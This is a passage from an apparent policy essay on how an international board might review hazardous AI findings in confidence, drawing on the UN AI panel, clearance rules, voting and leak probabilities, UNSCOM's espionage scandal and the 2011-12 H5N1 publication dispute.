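The UN General Assembly has tried to choose experts for the whole world. Its resolution 79/325 of August 2025 set the rules for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. After an open call for candidates, the Secretary-General recommends a list based on expertise and on geographical and gender balance, and the Assembly appoints the members. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Members must disclose conflicts of interest.

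The limit of two per nationality guarantees at least twenty nationalities, but it also means that Americans and Chinese can together hold at most four of the 40 places. That drawback is acceptable for a panel that assesses public evidence. It would be harder to accept on a board whose reviewers must understand an unpublished change to an advanced model, because many of the people with recent experience of such work are in the United States and China.

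In the Assembly's February 2026 vote on the list, 117 states voted in favor, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American representative objected that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate. The vote gave the experts the political backing of most states, which improves their legitimacy in the sociological sense. However, a review board appointed over American objections would have to ask the United States for findings and could expect to receive few.

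The *International AI Safety Report* uses government nominees instead. A UK government notice of the same name (2024, since updated) lists an advisory panel with representatives from the EU, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, the UN and 30 countries, including Britain and others invited to the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The panel advises the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, and the report may note dissenting views when members cannot agree.

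Pouget and colleagues point out that Britain gave the chair full editorial control, so members could object to the text but could not block it. Ireland's representative objected that the interim report's tone was "excessively negative". A review board could use the same arrangement for its technical assessments. An expert who doubted, say, whether the redacted version was safe could tell the delegates in a short dissent, but no single government's nominee could hold up the warning.

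The nomination rule would be a poor model. Pouget and colleagues note that only a few dozen countries took part and most were high-income. Zambia was not at Bletchley Park, so it would have had nobody on the panel. The report also could not use classified or company data, so its nominees never had to pass the checks that a secret board would impose.

### A confidential panel for AI research

In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose a confidential panel at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. It would handle papers that claim an advanced model is safe enough but rest on evidence too dangerous to publish. Five to seven reviewers would examine the evidence and publish a statement of 200 to 500 words on how well it supports the claim. The proposal has no force at the conference.

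Members would serve fixed three-year terms. They could be academics in tenured or tenure-track posts who have had no funding from a frontier AI company for 24 months, or staff of national AI safety institutes. An appendix, but not the main text, also allows researchers from independent evaluators such as METR, provided no single frontier developer supplies most of the evaluator's funding. Company researchers could advise when the voting members lacked the necessary expertise, but could not vote.

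The rules on conflicts of interest are stricter than NIH's. A member would have to stand aside after co-authorship within the past five years or a funding relationship with the submitting organisation within the past two. The same would apply if the member owned shares in the organisation other than through an ordinary index fund, or had an immediate relative employed there. Reviewers would work in a secure environment that logs their access and forbids local copies.

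Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that few people are qualified and that some of them have ties to the companies under review. Their rules would shrink the pool further, because papers on AI policy and safety can have many authors. The paper by Pouget and colleagues has 24 authors, and under a strict reading of the rules, each would have to recuse themselves from reviewing the others' submissions for five years. A review board that drew on this field would need many substitutes.

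The proposal allows 40 to 60 hours per submission for the whole panel, or roughly six to twelve hours for each member. This is enough time to check whether somebody else's tests support a claim. It is probably too little to reproduce the change to the hospital model and test a repair, so an AI board would also need technical staff to run experiments for its reviewers.

The panel's public statement would give its members' roles but not their names, though it would list anyone who recused themselves. Keeping individual judgements private protects reviewers from an angry company or, on an international board, an angry government. A board could keep those judgements private and still publish the names of all its members.

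### Staff of national AI safety institutes

National AI safety institutes employ many of the people who could run those experiments. Their staff already test advanced models, and some work with classified material. External evaluators embedded in AI companies may know particular models better, but they would be harder to call independent.

A reviewer employed by an institute would bring that institute's obligations to the board. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) explains why the British and American institutes might withhold findings from the international network of institutes. AI companies that share information voluntarily may stop if the institutes pass it on too widely. Leaks could also help rivals, since a test result alone can show them which line of research is worth pursuing.

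Thurnherr recommends that the two institutes should not, by default, share test results with the network before a model's release, though they might share them with trusted allies. The reasons for this caution are sensible, but they also give an institute's employee a stake in the board's decisions. If a British reviewer votes to send Zambia the details of a company's model, the company may refuse to let the British institute test its next one. A rule against owning shares would not address this conflict. The board could reduce it by having reviewers take leave from their institutes during their terms, although most would expect to go back.

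The institutes' legal position is also weak in places. Rost notes that British ministers created the UK AI Security Institute without legislation. Its mandate changed twice in 15 months, moving from broad AI safety towards national security and leaving out bias and discrimination. It tests models only when companies agree, and when a company declines, nobody has to tell Parliament. Rost rates the institute's legitimacy as "strained" but its accountability as better, because it publishes evaluation reports and parliamentary committees can question it.

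Rost's criticism matters more for a board than for ordinary testing. A minister who can redirect an institute without a vote in Parliament can also redirect its staff, including any serving as reviewers. Zambian patients would depend on those reviewers but could not vote the minister out. A law could help by requiring an institute's staff to follow the board's rules while they serve on it, and by protecting their jobs if they vote against their government's wishes.

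### Who can pass the checks

To read the full file, a reviewer would probably need a security clearance, which a government grants after investigating matters such as a person's finances, criminal record and foreign contacts. Governments mostly clear their own citizens. In the United States, Executive Order 12968 generally reserves eligibility for citizens and allows other people only limited access, when the government needs their special expertise. One country's clearance counts in another only if the two governments have agreed to recognise it. Without such an agreement, Japan could refuse to show a Japanese file to a reviewer whom Zambia fully trusted.

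Checks on company ties rule out other candidates, and official bodies disagree about how strict these checks should be. The US National Biodefense Science Board, which advises the government on biological and other threats, gives four of its 13 voting seats to the drug, biotechnology and device industries. Appointees must complete financial disclosures, according to *Apply To Become a Part of the National Biodefense Science Board (NBSB)*, a call for members from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR). Vishwarupe and colleagues would give company researchers no votes.

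For the hospital finding, the stricter rule is better. The companies that supply the hospital software know how to fix it, so reviewers should question them. But a supplier may want to keep the weakness secret until its lawyers are ready or until after a large sale, and that delay does not help patients.

These rules count a reviewer's investments as a possible conflict, but not the interests of the reviewer's country. A Chinese reviewer judging a Chinese company's model has a national interest in the outcome, and so does a reviewer from any state whose intelligence service could use the method. A board cannot exclude all of them without losing much of its expertise, but it could require that the person who writes the technical assessment come from neither the developer's country nor the finder's.

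States may also want to refuse particular people, as they already can with nuclear inspectors. Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, the Agency needs a state's consent before it assigns an inspector there. The state has 30 days to reply to a proposed name, and it can later object to someone it has accepted. If it objects, the Agency must propose someone else. If repeated refusals hinder inspections, the Agency's director-general can refer the matter to the Board of Governors.

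In September 2023 Iran used this right against several experienced inspectors. Although it refused them individually, the refusals together weakened the inspections. The Agency's director-general, Rafael Grossi, said Iran had effectively removed about a third of the core group of the most experienced inspectors assigned to the country.

Letting states refuse some reviewers seems reasonable, because a government may have evidence that a candidate works for a foreign intelligence service but be unable to reveal how it knows. But if China could refuse any number of reviewers in the hospital case, it could reject everyone with experience of attacks on medical systems. The board could let each state refuse two reviewers per case without giving reasons, and require evidence for any further refusals. A replacement should have the same expertise and come from the same region as the person refused.

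### How clearance undoes a regional quota

Suppose a board has 20 expert reviewers, four from each of the UN's five regional groups. Japan classifies the hospital finding and will show the full version only to people whose clearances it recognises. The numbers in the last column are invented, but they follow a pattern one would expect if recognition depends mainly on security agreements among allies.

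| Regional group | Reviewers under the quota | Reviewers who can read the full file |
|---|---:|---:|
| Western Europe and others | 4 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 4 | 2 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 4 | 2 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 1 |
| Africa | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 9 |

The Western group holds four of the 20 places but supplies four of the nine reviewers who can read the file. Its members would need seven other votes for a majority if all 20 reviewers voted, but only one if voting were limited to those nine. Letting everyone vote would restore the formal balance, but the African reviewers would then be judging a finding from a summary written by their colleagues.

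Clearance can also change who fills the African places. A Zambian scientist who has lived in London for twenty years and also holds British citizenship may pass British vetting easily, and the board could count that person toward the African quota. Someone who runs computer systems at a hospital in Lusaka would know the region's hospitals far better but would have little chance of getting a clearance that Japan accepts. Both would satisfy a nationality rule. The UN panel's limit on shared affiliations would not help either, since it limits how many members can come from one employer but does not require any of them to work in the region they represent.

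The board could avoid much of this by applying its quota to the people who can read the full file. If the rules required four African readers, the board would have to clear four before starting work. It would need its own vetting service, recognised by all members, and money to vet candidates from countries that have no suitable agency. States would accept this only if they trusted the service, and some would refuse to show the board their most sensitive findings. The other members would at least see such a refusal, whereas the balance in the table could fail without anyone outside the board noticing.

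Vetting can also take months, so the board would have to clear a pool of reviewers before it received any findings. A hospital technician in Lusaka who applied for clearance on the day the finding arrived would probably still be waiting when the repair was ready.

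## How a board's size and voting rule affect errors and leaks

Anyone cleared to read the hospital finding could leak it through carelessness, for money, or in the sincere belief that publishing it would save lives, and any member with a vote could misjudge the case. Simple probability gives only a rough idea of how these risks change as a board grows, because governments vote in blocs, read the same evidence and differ in how well they keep secrets.

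### The most optimistic holder decides

Suppose that fifteen institutes in different countries have all discovered the change that makes the model dangerous to hospitals. Each wants what is best for everyone and asks whether publishing the method would do more good than harm. If publishing would in fact do more harm, most of the institutes will probably see this, but the method will still become public if even one of them misjudges and publishes it.

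Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, model this situation. Each holder estimates the value of acting, and the estimate equals the true value plus a random error. A holder acts if its estimate is above zero. When the true value is negative, each holder has some probability p of wrongly thinking it positive. If the errors are independent, the chance that none of n holders acts is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one of them acts is:

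1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If fifteen institutes hold a finding and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly publishing it (p = 0.1), the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79 per cent. The value of p is only illustrative, since nobody has measured how often institutes misjudge such findings.

Nobody in the model is selfish, and individual estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, but the outcome depends on the highest estimate. Averaging many independent estimates tends to bring a group closer to the truth, whereas the highest of fifteen estimates will usually be further above the truth than the highest of three.

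According to Bostrom and colleagues, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked until the late 1970s, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that this secrecy let a security elite set nuclear policy without public scrutiny. Whether or not they were right, they overrode all four governments by piecing the mechanism together and publishing it.

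A holder could correct for the unilateralist's curse on its own by asking what it would believe if it learned that everyone else had decided against acting. In one version of the model, a lone holder should act whenever it estimates the value of acting to be above zero. With two holders, each should wait for an estimate of at least 0.54 standard deviations of the error, and with four, at least 1. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually reason this way. An institute would also have to guess how many others had made the same discovery.

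Requiring every institute to obey its own country's law doesn't help enough either. Bostrom and colleagues point out that this only moves the problem from institutes to countries, because the country most favourable to an action is the one most likely to allow it. This is one of the better arguments for an international board.

### Majorities and vetoes

Holders can also agree to vote and accept the result. In a simulation with five holders, Bostrom and colleagues found that majority voting came close to the best possible outcome. With fifteen members, a harmful release would require eight to make the same mistake. The table assumes that members judge independently and that each is correct with probability 0.9, whether the release is harmful or justified.

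| Votes needed to release, out of 15 | Chance that a harmful release passes | Chance that a justified release passes |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 (any member can release) | 79% | Almost 100% |
| 8 (majority) | 0.003% | 99.997% |
| 10 (two-thirds) | 0.00002% | 99.8% |
| 15 (every member has a veto) | Almost 0% | 21% |

The last row shows the unilateralist's curse in reverse. If all fifteen members must agree, a justified warning to hospitals passes only when nobody wrongly objects, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁵, or about 21 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues treat such vetoes as mathematically the same problem with the sign changed, and cite the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. Some of those vetoes protect national interests, while others may come from an honest but unusually pessimistic view of a resolution's effects.

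Vetoes do less damage on a very small council. If the United States and China were the only members and both had to agree, then under the same assumptions a justified release would pass 81 per cent of the time and a harmful one 1 per cent of the time. That is a respectable result, but it depends on both governments considering what is best for everyone, which is a strong assumption for two rivals with intelligence services.

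The effect of a veto also depends on what happens when members disagree. If a finding stays secret until everyone approves its release, a veto produces too much secrecy. If it becomes public unless everyone approves a restriction, a single optimistic member can force publication, and the risk of a harmful release with fifteen members is again 79 per cent. The US–China agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues applies the second rule to emergency measures, which lapse after thirty days unless both governments extend them.

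A board could sensibly require more votes to publish the full method than to send a warning. Publication can't be undone, whereas members who wrongly reject a warning can vote again the following week. The table suggests that the stricter rule would block few justified releases, since 99.8 per cent still pass when the threshold rises from eight votes to ten. For warnings, a simple majority is better, because hospitals remain exposed while members argue.

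#### Who votes, and who accepts defeat

Bostrom and colleagues mostly consider a vote among those able to take the action, who are fairly easy to identify, but they note that millions of people without a vote may have to live with the result. They also note that the vote may be skewed, because some agents cannot act only because they decided long ago that the action was a bad idea. A state that never built a testing institute because it thought the research too dangerous would have no vote on the hospital finding, while states that had pressed ahead would. Both problems are reasons to give votes to some states that could not have made the finding themselves.

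A board may also have reason to exclude some capable states. A government that intends to publish a finding however the board votes gains influence over the other members by voting but gives up nothing. Excluding it seems fair and might encourage others to accept votes they lose. But that government would still have the finding, and a board may prefer to keep an unreliable member in its discussions.

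Individuals can also refuse to accept defeat. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, presumably against the judgement of most people with the same clearance. Bostrom and colleagues raise this case against their own proposal and concede that unilateral action may historically have done more good than harm. They add that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a vote including outsiders might have supported Ellsberg. A forum essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, takes the concession to mean that history does not support their case, which slightly overstates what they wrote.

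The lesson of the Ellsberg case is that a reviewer who has read the hospital finding and lost the vote can still publish it. Security vetting would probably not identify someone who leaks on principle.

### Blocs and shared evidence

The 0.003 per cent error rate for majority voting depends heavily on members making errors independently. If eight of the fifteen members belong to an alliance and always vote together, their shared view decides every case. If that view is wrong 10 per cent of the time, so is the board, which makes its error rate about 3,000 times as high with the same size and voting rule.

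A smaller bloc does less harm, but the harm is still large. If five of the fifteen members vote together and the other ten judge independently, a harmful release passes about 0.7 per cent of the time, roughly 200 times as often as when all fifteen judge independently.

Shared evidence has a similar effect. The members would all read about the same tests of the hospital model, probably in the same technical assessment. If that assessment wrongly listed a redacted version as safe, nearly everyone might approve it, and adding twenty more members who read the same assessment would hardly help. A board could preserve some independence by having a second team repeat the crucial test without seeing the first team's result. It could also ask members to write down a provisional judgement before hearing anyone else's.

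Correlated errors can improve a board's results, because the more alike its members think, the more a board of any size performs like one person. If the fifteen institutes in the earlier example each had a 10 per cent chance of error but always erred together, the chance that at least one would wrongly publish would fall from 79 per cent to 10 per cent. If fifteen members with vetoes always agreed, the chance that a justified release would pass would rise from 21 per cent to 90 per cent.

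### The same formula for leaks

The formula also gives the chance of a leak if p is the probability that a particular member leaks a finding before the restriction ends. If p is 2 per cent, again purely for illustration, a council of two has a 4 per cent risk of a leak, a council of fifteen a 26 per cent risk, and a board of 35, the size of the IAEA's, a 51 per cent risk. Unlike a member's bad judgement, a leak can't be corrected by the other members' votes.

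The risk of a leak depends as much on how long a finding stays secret as on the board's size. If each member's 2 per cent chance of leaking applies to a three-month restriction, a year of secrecy contains four such periods, and the chance of at least one leak from a fifteen-member board rises to about 70 per cent. A board that cannot become smaller can still reduce the risk by ending restrictions as soon as the repair is in place.

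The assumption that every member is equally secure is probably the least realistic one. Suppose that fourteen members each have a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking and the fifteenth, whose ministry uses old computers and shared passwords, has a 20 per cent chance. The chance of at least one leak is then about 25 per cent, almost the same as for fifteen members at 2 per cent each. Without the weak member, it falls to about 7 per cent. A board of 35 members at 0.5 per cent each would have a risk of about 16 per cent, lower than that of the fifteen-member board with one weak member.

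Leaks may not be independent either. If members can read the file only on the board's own computers, a single break-in exposes it whether the board has two members or 35. Adding a member then mainly adds the risk that one more person talks. But if each government keeps its own copy, counting members understates the risk of a leak, because a ministry might show its copy to dozens of officials.

### What confidentiality does to sharing

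No source gives the true value of p for an international organisation. The closest evidence comes from two works by the political scientists Carnegie and Carson on what happens when such organisations become better at keeping secrets. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019) examines nuclear intelligence, and *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020) extends the argument to war crimes, trade and foreign investment.

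Carnegie and Carson start from the premise that a state often has evidence that another has broken the rules but fears the consequences of publishing it. During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs that revealed the location of mass graves. Serbian leaders could then send people back to dig up the graves and scatter the evidence. Carnegie and Carson call the harm from such changes in behaviour an adaptation cost. A state faces a disclosure dilemma when it would gain from exposing a violation but would also suffer this harm.

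A state with sensitive evidence can publish it, stay silent, or give it in full to an organisation with a confidentiality system. The organisation's experts check the evidence against other sources, and the organisation announces a conclusion without the sensitive details. The check matters because a state that publishes only its own conclusion may seem to be making a self-serving accusation. Zambia's health ministry might have the same doubt if Japan warned it, without giving evidence, to stop using a Chinese product. The ministry would have more reason to act if a board's experts had confirmed the warning.

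Carnegie and Carson use interviews, archives and statistics. In each field, they compare the periods before and after an organisation changed its protections. According to *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of the book, they also collected data on 106 international organisations and found that almost half have some process for handling sensitive information.

The nuclear case is the most relevant to a review board. Until the early 1990s, the IAEA mainly checked what states declared about their own nuclear activities. After the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme, it began to accept intelligence from members about other members. Carnegie and Carson tracked intelligence disclosures to the IAEA and examined every known case of nuclear proliferation. They found that stronger protection of intelligence led states to share more of it, and that fewer suspected nuclear facilities followed.

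Similarly, the United States supported the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia with money and diplomacy but at first withheld intelligence linking top leaders to atrocities. After the tribunal adopted procedures to protect such material, American officials shared key information that helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević, then president of Yugoslavia.

These results support the idea that a board with good security would receive more findings than one without it. How many more is harder to judge, because a before-and-after comparison cannot fully separate the effect of a new confidentiality system from the effects of everything else that changed at the time. In a 2018 draft of the book's theory chapter, Carnegie and Carson argue that the end of the Cold War made the IAEA's reforms possible. The same event could also have made governments more willing to share, and the discovery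 of Iraq's programme gave them another reason to do so.

Sharing can also remain unfair even when states share more. The United States gives the IAEA more intelligence than any other state does, and *Briefly Noted* reports that the Agency has examined American adversaries such as Iran more closely than friends such as Pakistan. In 1978 American officials had clear signs that Pakistan had misled them about its weapons programme, yet they kept quiet. A review board might likewise receive many American findings about Chinese models and few about American ones. No confidentiality system can prevent this, because the board does not know what a government has withheld.

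#### How well the secrets held

Carnegie and Carson found the protections "surprisingly robust" at bodies such as the IAEA and the World Trade Organization. The draft chapter gives several reasons. States usually share sensitive material with a few vetted staff rather than the whole organisation. Small bodies with narrow tasks keep secrets better than the large UN bureaucracy, and some develop an office culture that rewards discretion.

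Much of this evidence comes from people who work with the systems, who may overestimate their own security or not know about a successful theft. One of them admitted that members expect a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of the organisation's systems. Members tolerate this because most other governments, companies and criminals still cannot get in.

That bargain would be worse for the hospital finding. A trade body can survive a foreign intelligence service reading a company's accounts, but a service that reads the hospital finding gets a working method of attack. The states with the best hackers are also best able to use it. The board would still have kept the method from criminal gangs, which matters a good deal to hospitals, but it could offer little assurance that the most capable governments would not get it.

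The IAEA's record is mostly evidence about whether a small group of specialists can keep secrets, and provides little evidence about whether a 35-member board can. As the draft chapter explains, American officials might trust only a few governments on the Agency's Board, perhaps Britain and Australia, with raw intelligence, yet need the votes of others, such as Ghana and Estonia. The confidentiality system addresses this by letting the Agency's staff study the raw intelligence and report their conclusions to the whole Board.

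### American spying through UN weapons inspectors

Specialists can keep a secret from outsiders and still work for a government that wants to exploit it. This happened in Iraq in the 1990s, at an inspectorate that relied on states for staff and equipment.

The UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991, after the Gulf War, to verify that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. Its inspectors soon met organised concealment, and because UNSCOM had no intelligence section, it asked governments for help. TIME's *Bugging Saddam* (1999) reported that the United States lent a U-2 spy plane and crew and supplied satellite photographs. According to UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, at least 40 other countries contributed. Russia's contribution included a senior KGB officer.

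In 1995 a defector described how Saddam Hussein's security forces were hiding the weapons. Inspectors then obtained radio scanners from Israel and carried them around Iraq in backpacks, while British analysts worked through thousands of hours of recordings. By the end of 1997 Butler feared the inspectors would be in danger if Iraqi guards searched their bags. American agencies offered hidden devices that needed no operator, and in March 1998 US military intelligence officers entered Baghdad as part of an UNSCOM team to install them. The devices sent their recordings by satellite to the headquarters of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American eavesdropping service.

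UNSCOM had requested this help, but it no longer controlled what the devices collected. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the United States gave Butler and his American deputy the recordings relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. The rest included information about Saddam Hussein's protection, because the same forces guarded him and the weapons. American newspapers reported that this information helped the United States choose targets for air strikes in December 1998. Officials told TIME that the recordings could help identify targets but had been only moderately useful.

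A separate operation was worse, because UNSCOM apparently knew nothing about it. In 1996 American technicians installed equipment to relay pictures from UNSCOM's cameras at Iraqi sites to its Baghdad office. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, citing a *Washington Post* investigation, reports that the technicians also hid antennas in the equipment to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units, which had nothing to do with UNSCOM's task. The newspaper relied on unnamed officials. A White House spokesman quoted in CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* would not comment on whether UNSCOM knew, but said that everything the United States did was meant to support the inspectors.

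The affair badly damaged UNSCOM's credibility, but it did not by itself end the inspections. Iraq had stopped them in August 1998 and banned monitoring in October, months before the newspaper reports. The reports strengthened the position of governments that wanted to abolish UNSCOM and gave substance to an Iraqi complaint that others had found easy to dismiss.

#### A successor with its own staff

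In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Governments had lent UNSCOM most of its staff and paid their salaries. Under the organisational plan published by the United Nations (2000), most of the new staff would be UN employees, bound by Article 100 of the UN Charter. That article forbids them to seek or accept instructions from any government, and forbids governments to try to influence them.

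The plan also closed off some less obvious ways for information to leak. Outside specialists who joined an inspection would first complete UNMOVIC's own training and then work on UN contracts. Experts paid by their governments could take part only in special circumstances and with the chairman's express approval. Staff would share the sites and timing of inspections only with colleagues who needed to know them.

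UNMOVIC's new chairman, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, wanted staff to owe complete allegiance to UNMOVIC and the UN, according to Arms Control Today's *Blix Assumes Charge of UNMOVIC; Security Council Debates Oil-for-Food*. By October 2002 the British government knew of seven British nationals working there full-time. A minister told Parliament that UNMOVIC had no obligation to tell London whom it hired (Hansard, 2002). A small share of Iraq's oil exports paid for UNMOVIC's work (UNMOVIC, *Basic facts*, 2003), which also helped its independence because no donor could easily withdraw the money.

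Changing who pays inspectors does not guarantee their loyalty. When the new teams arrived in Baghdad, Blix could not rule out that some members were spies and said any intelligence agents would have to leave, according to a Reuters report quoted by the Institute for Public Accuracy. The reform did remove an excuse, because an UNMOVIC inspector who reported to a ministry was plainly breaking the rules, while an UNSCOM inspector on loan could reasonably feel answerable to the ministry that paid the salary.

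Refusing all help from governments would have been a mistake too. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, concludes that intelligence sharing creates risks for both sides but is critical to verifying arms control agreements. An AI board would also have to decide whether to accept governments' help, since it would need powerful computers and skilled engineers to reproduce the change to the hospital model. If the United States lent both, American technicians could copy the file while maintaining the machines. The board should therefore own the equipment it uses to store and test findings, even if a member could lend it faster equipment.

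### Does a wider board have to leak more?

If every member receives the full finding, a larger board is more likely to leak it, unless the added members are perfectly secure. The increase depends on p, the chance that any one member leaks. At 0.1 per cent per member, a board of 35 would have a risk of only about 3 per cent. But the UNSCOM affair is a reason to doubt that a small board of powerful states would be safe. The United States was an authorised participant, and it misused its access without necessarily leaking anything to outsiders. A council of two might keep the hospital method secret while both members prepared to use it.

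However, a wider board doesn't need more readers if its delegates vote on an assessment by a few experts. The next table shows the effect of adding readers, assuming as before that each wrongly favours a harmful release with probability 0.1 and leaks with probability 0.02, independently of the others.

| Readers of the full file | Chance that a majority of readers wrongly favours release | Chance that at least one reader leaks |
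|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 6% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 10% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 13% |
| 15 | 0.003% | 26% |

The first few readers catch most mistakes. Going from five readers to fifteen lowers the chance of a wrong majority by less than one percentage point but raises the chance of a leak by about 16 points. Different inputs would change these numbers, but the pattern would hold as long as readers are usually right and leaks are not extremely rare. If readers' judgements were correlated, the case for a small group would be stronger, because the later readers would catch even fewer mistakes.

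Accuracy alone is therefore little reason to show the hospital method to fifteen governments. A state can read only the assessment and still vote and tell the board about its own hospitals.

Five reviewers could include one from each of the UN's five regional groups, so an African reviewer could check the file on behalf of African members. That person would be the only reviewer for a whole continent, and the other four could outvote them. But before the African members voted on the assessment, the reviewer could tell them, without revealing the method, that it was wrong.

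## The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Governments have come closest to releasing a hazardous finding on a need-to-know basis in a dispute over two papers on bird flu. The United States asked two scientific journals to publish the conclusions without the details, and promised to find a way to give the details to people who needed them. Nobody built that system, and within seven months the journals had published both papers with the details.

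### Two experiments and a first review

H5N1 is a flu virus that spreads easily among birds but rarely infects people. By 2012 about 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it had died, most of them after contact with infected birds. Health officials feared that the virus might evolve to pass between people as easily as ordinary flu, but nobody knew whether it could.

Two laboratories funded by NIH used different methods to produce versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one laboratory at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The results showed health officials that the danger of airborne spread was real and which genetic changes to look for in wild viruses. The same details might help someone make a dangerous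 virus deliberately.

Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, an American journal, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*, a British one, so no government had authority over both a laboratory and the journal that would publish its work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2013), NIH did not know that the results could be misused until the researchers submitted their papers.

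NSABB, the US government's biosecurity advisory board, began its review in October 2011. In the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Biological Security* (2012), a hearing record, acting chair Paul Keim says that members unanimously opposed full publication and chose redacted publication in a split vote. The board gave *Science* its advice verbally on November 30 and in writing the next day, according to Bionity's *U.S. National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommends Science to publish*.

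In a statement on December 20, NIH announced the recommendation that the journals print the general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The US health department agreed and passed the advice to the authors and editors, who were free to ignore it. *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), from the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, reprints the NIH statement.

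The same statement said that the government was working on secure access for people with "a legitimate need" for the details. Approved recipients would have read the full papers, and everyone else a redacted version. The statement did not say who would qualify, who would decide, or what would happen to a recipient who passed the details on. Yet both journals had agreed to redact the papers only if the government provided this access, as Butler (2012) reported in *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*.

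### The countries that had supplied the virus

In January 2012 Fouchier and the head of his institute, Ab Osterhaus, complained that researchers everywhere seemed to be following "the advice of one country". They wrote in *The fight over flu* that most of the human deaths had occurred in Asia and the Middle East. They had an interest in seeing the work published, but the complaint was fair. The 22 NSABB members who signed a public explanation of the board's advice that month all worked at American institutions.

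Some of the affected countries had a further claim because both laboratories had obtained their virus samples through a network run by the World Health Organization (WHO), to which countries send flu viruses for study. Countries that send samples expect something in return, and after Indonesia stopped sharing its own, WHO's members negotiated the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. The agreement, which they adopted in May 2011, put sharing viruses and sharing the resulting benefits "on equal footing". On December 30, ten days after NIH's announcement, WHO said that the H5N1 research must not undermine the agreement.

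This was a weak legal argument. WHO acknowledged that the researchers had received their samples before negotiations on the Framework began. The specific rule WHO cited requires laboratories to collaborate with scientists in the country of origin and give them credit, but it does not create a right to read every result.

The moral claim was stronger, because a country that had handed over a virus found in its territory could reasonably object if another government decided whether its health officials could read about what the virus might become. It could also stop sending samples. The Congressional Research Service warned that some countries might see restricted access as contrary to the Framework and share fewer viruses. That would weaken flu surveillance, which was one of the main things the research was meant to help.

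### The meeting in Geneva

On January 20, 2012, the two teams and other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work to allow international discussion. WHO then invited 22 people to a closed meeting in Geneva on February 16 and 17. Avian Flu Diary's *WHO Releases List of Participants* (2012) reproduces their names and posts, which fall into the following groups.

| Work | People | Where they worked |
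|---|---:|---|
| Flu centres and virology laboratories | 12 | United States (3), Netherlands (2), mainland China, Hong Kong, Australia, Britain, Indonesia, Japan, Vietnam |
| Health ministries, public health institutes and research funders | 5 | Indonesia (2), Netherlands (2), United States |
| Scientific journals | 2 | Britain (*Nature*), United States (*Science*) |
| Chair of NSABB | 1 | United States |
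| Research evaluation agency | 1 | France |
| Ethics and health law | 1 | South Africa |

Ten of the 22 participants came from the United States and the Netherlands, where the experiments were done. Seven had already dealt with the papers or the research: Fouchier, Kawaoka, Osterhaus, the two editors, Keim, and Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH institute that paid for the work. Indonesia sent three people and Vietnam one, so officials from countries with H5N1 outbreaks had at least a chance to speak.

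Participants read the full and redacted versions of both papers under strict security and heard from the two researchers. They also traced how the virus samples had travelled from their countries of origin to the laboratories. WHO asked them to set aside the wider ethical debate and find practical answers on who should see the results and what should happen to the modified viruses.

#### Why the group rejected restricted distribution

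WHO's report of the meeting gives several reasons for rejecting the American plan. No system existed for limiting access, and creating one would require international agreement on security, conditions of access, governance and liability. The people who needed the details belonged to many kinds of organisation in many countries, and the group doubted that the details would stay confidential among them. National and international laws slowed the process, while health officials wanted the information urgently.

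Some participants also argued that redaction would not work even with a good distribution system. The laboratories had used familiar methods, so knowledgeable scientists could work out what was missing. Richard Ebright, a biodefence expert at Rutgers University, told Butler that many flu researchers had already seen the papers.

This argument is less decisive than it looks. If specialists can fill the gaps in a redacted paper, redaction does not stop a hostile specialist, but it may still stop someone with less skill. Specialists working on defence would also lose less by receiving only the redacted version. The practical objections were harder to answer. Even the American officials present accepted that nobody could set up a system quickly, and CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reports that the group was unanimous on this point.

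The group concluded that redaction was not viable for these two papers. It preferred full publication after a delay, during which experts would review laboratory safety and WHO would explain the research to the public. Keim and Fauci did not support full publication. Participants thought other findings might need a restricted channel in future, and Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said he hoped one would exist by the next time such a case arose.

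#### Too many flu researchers?

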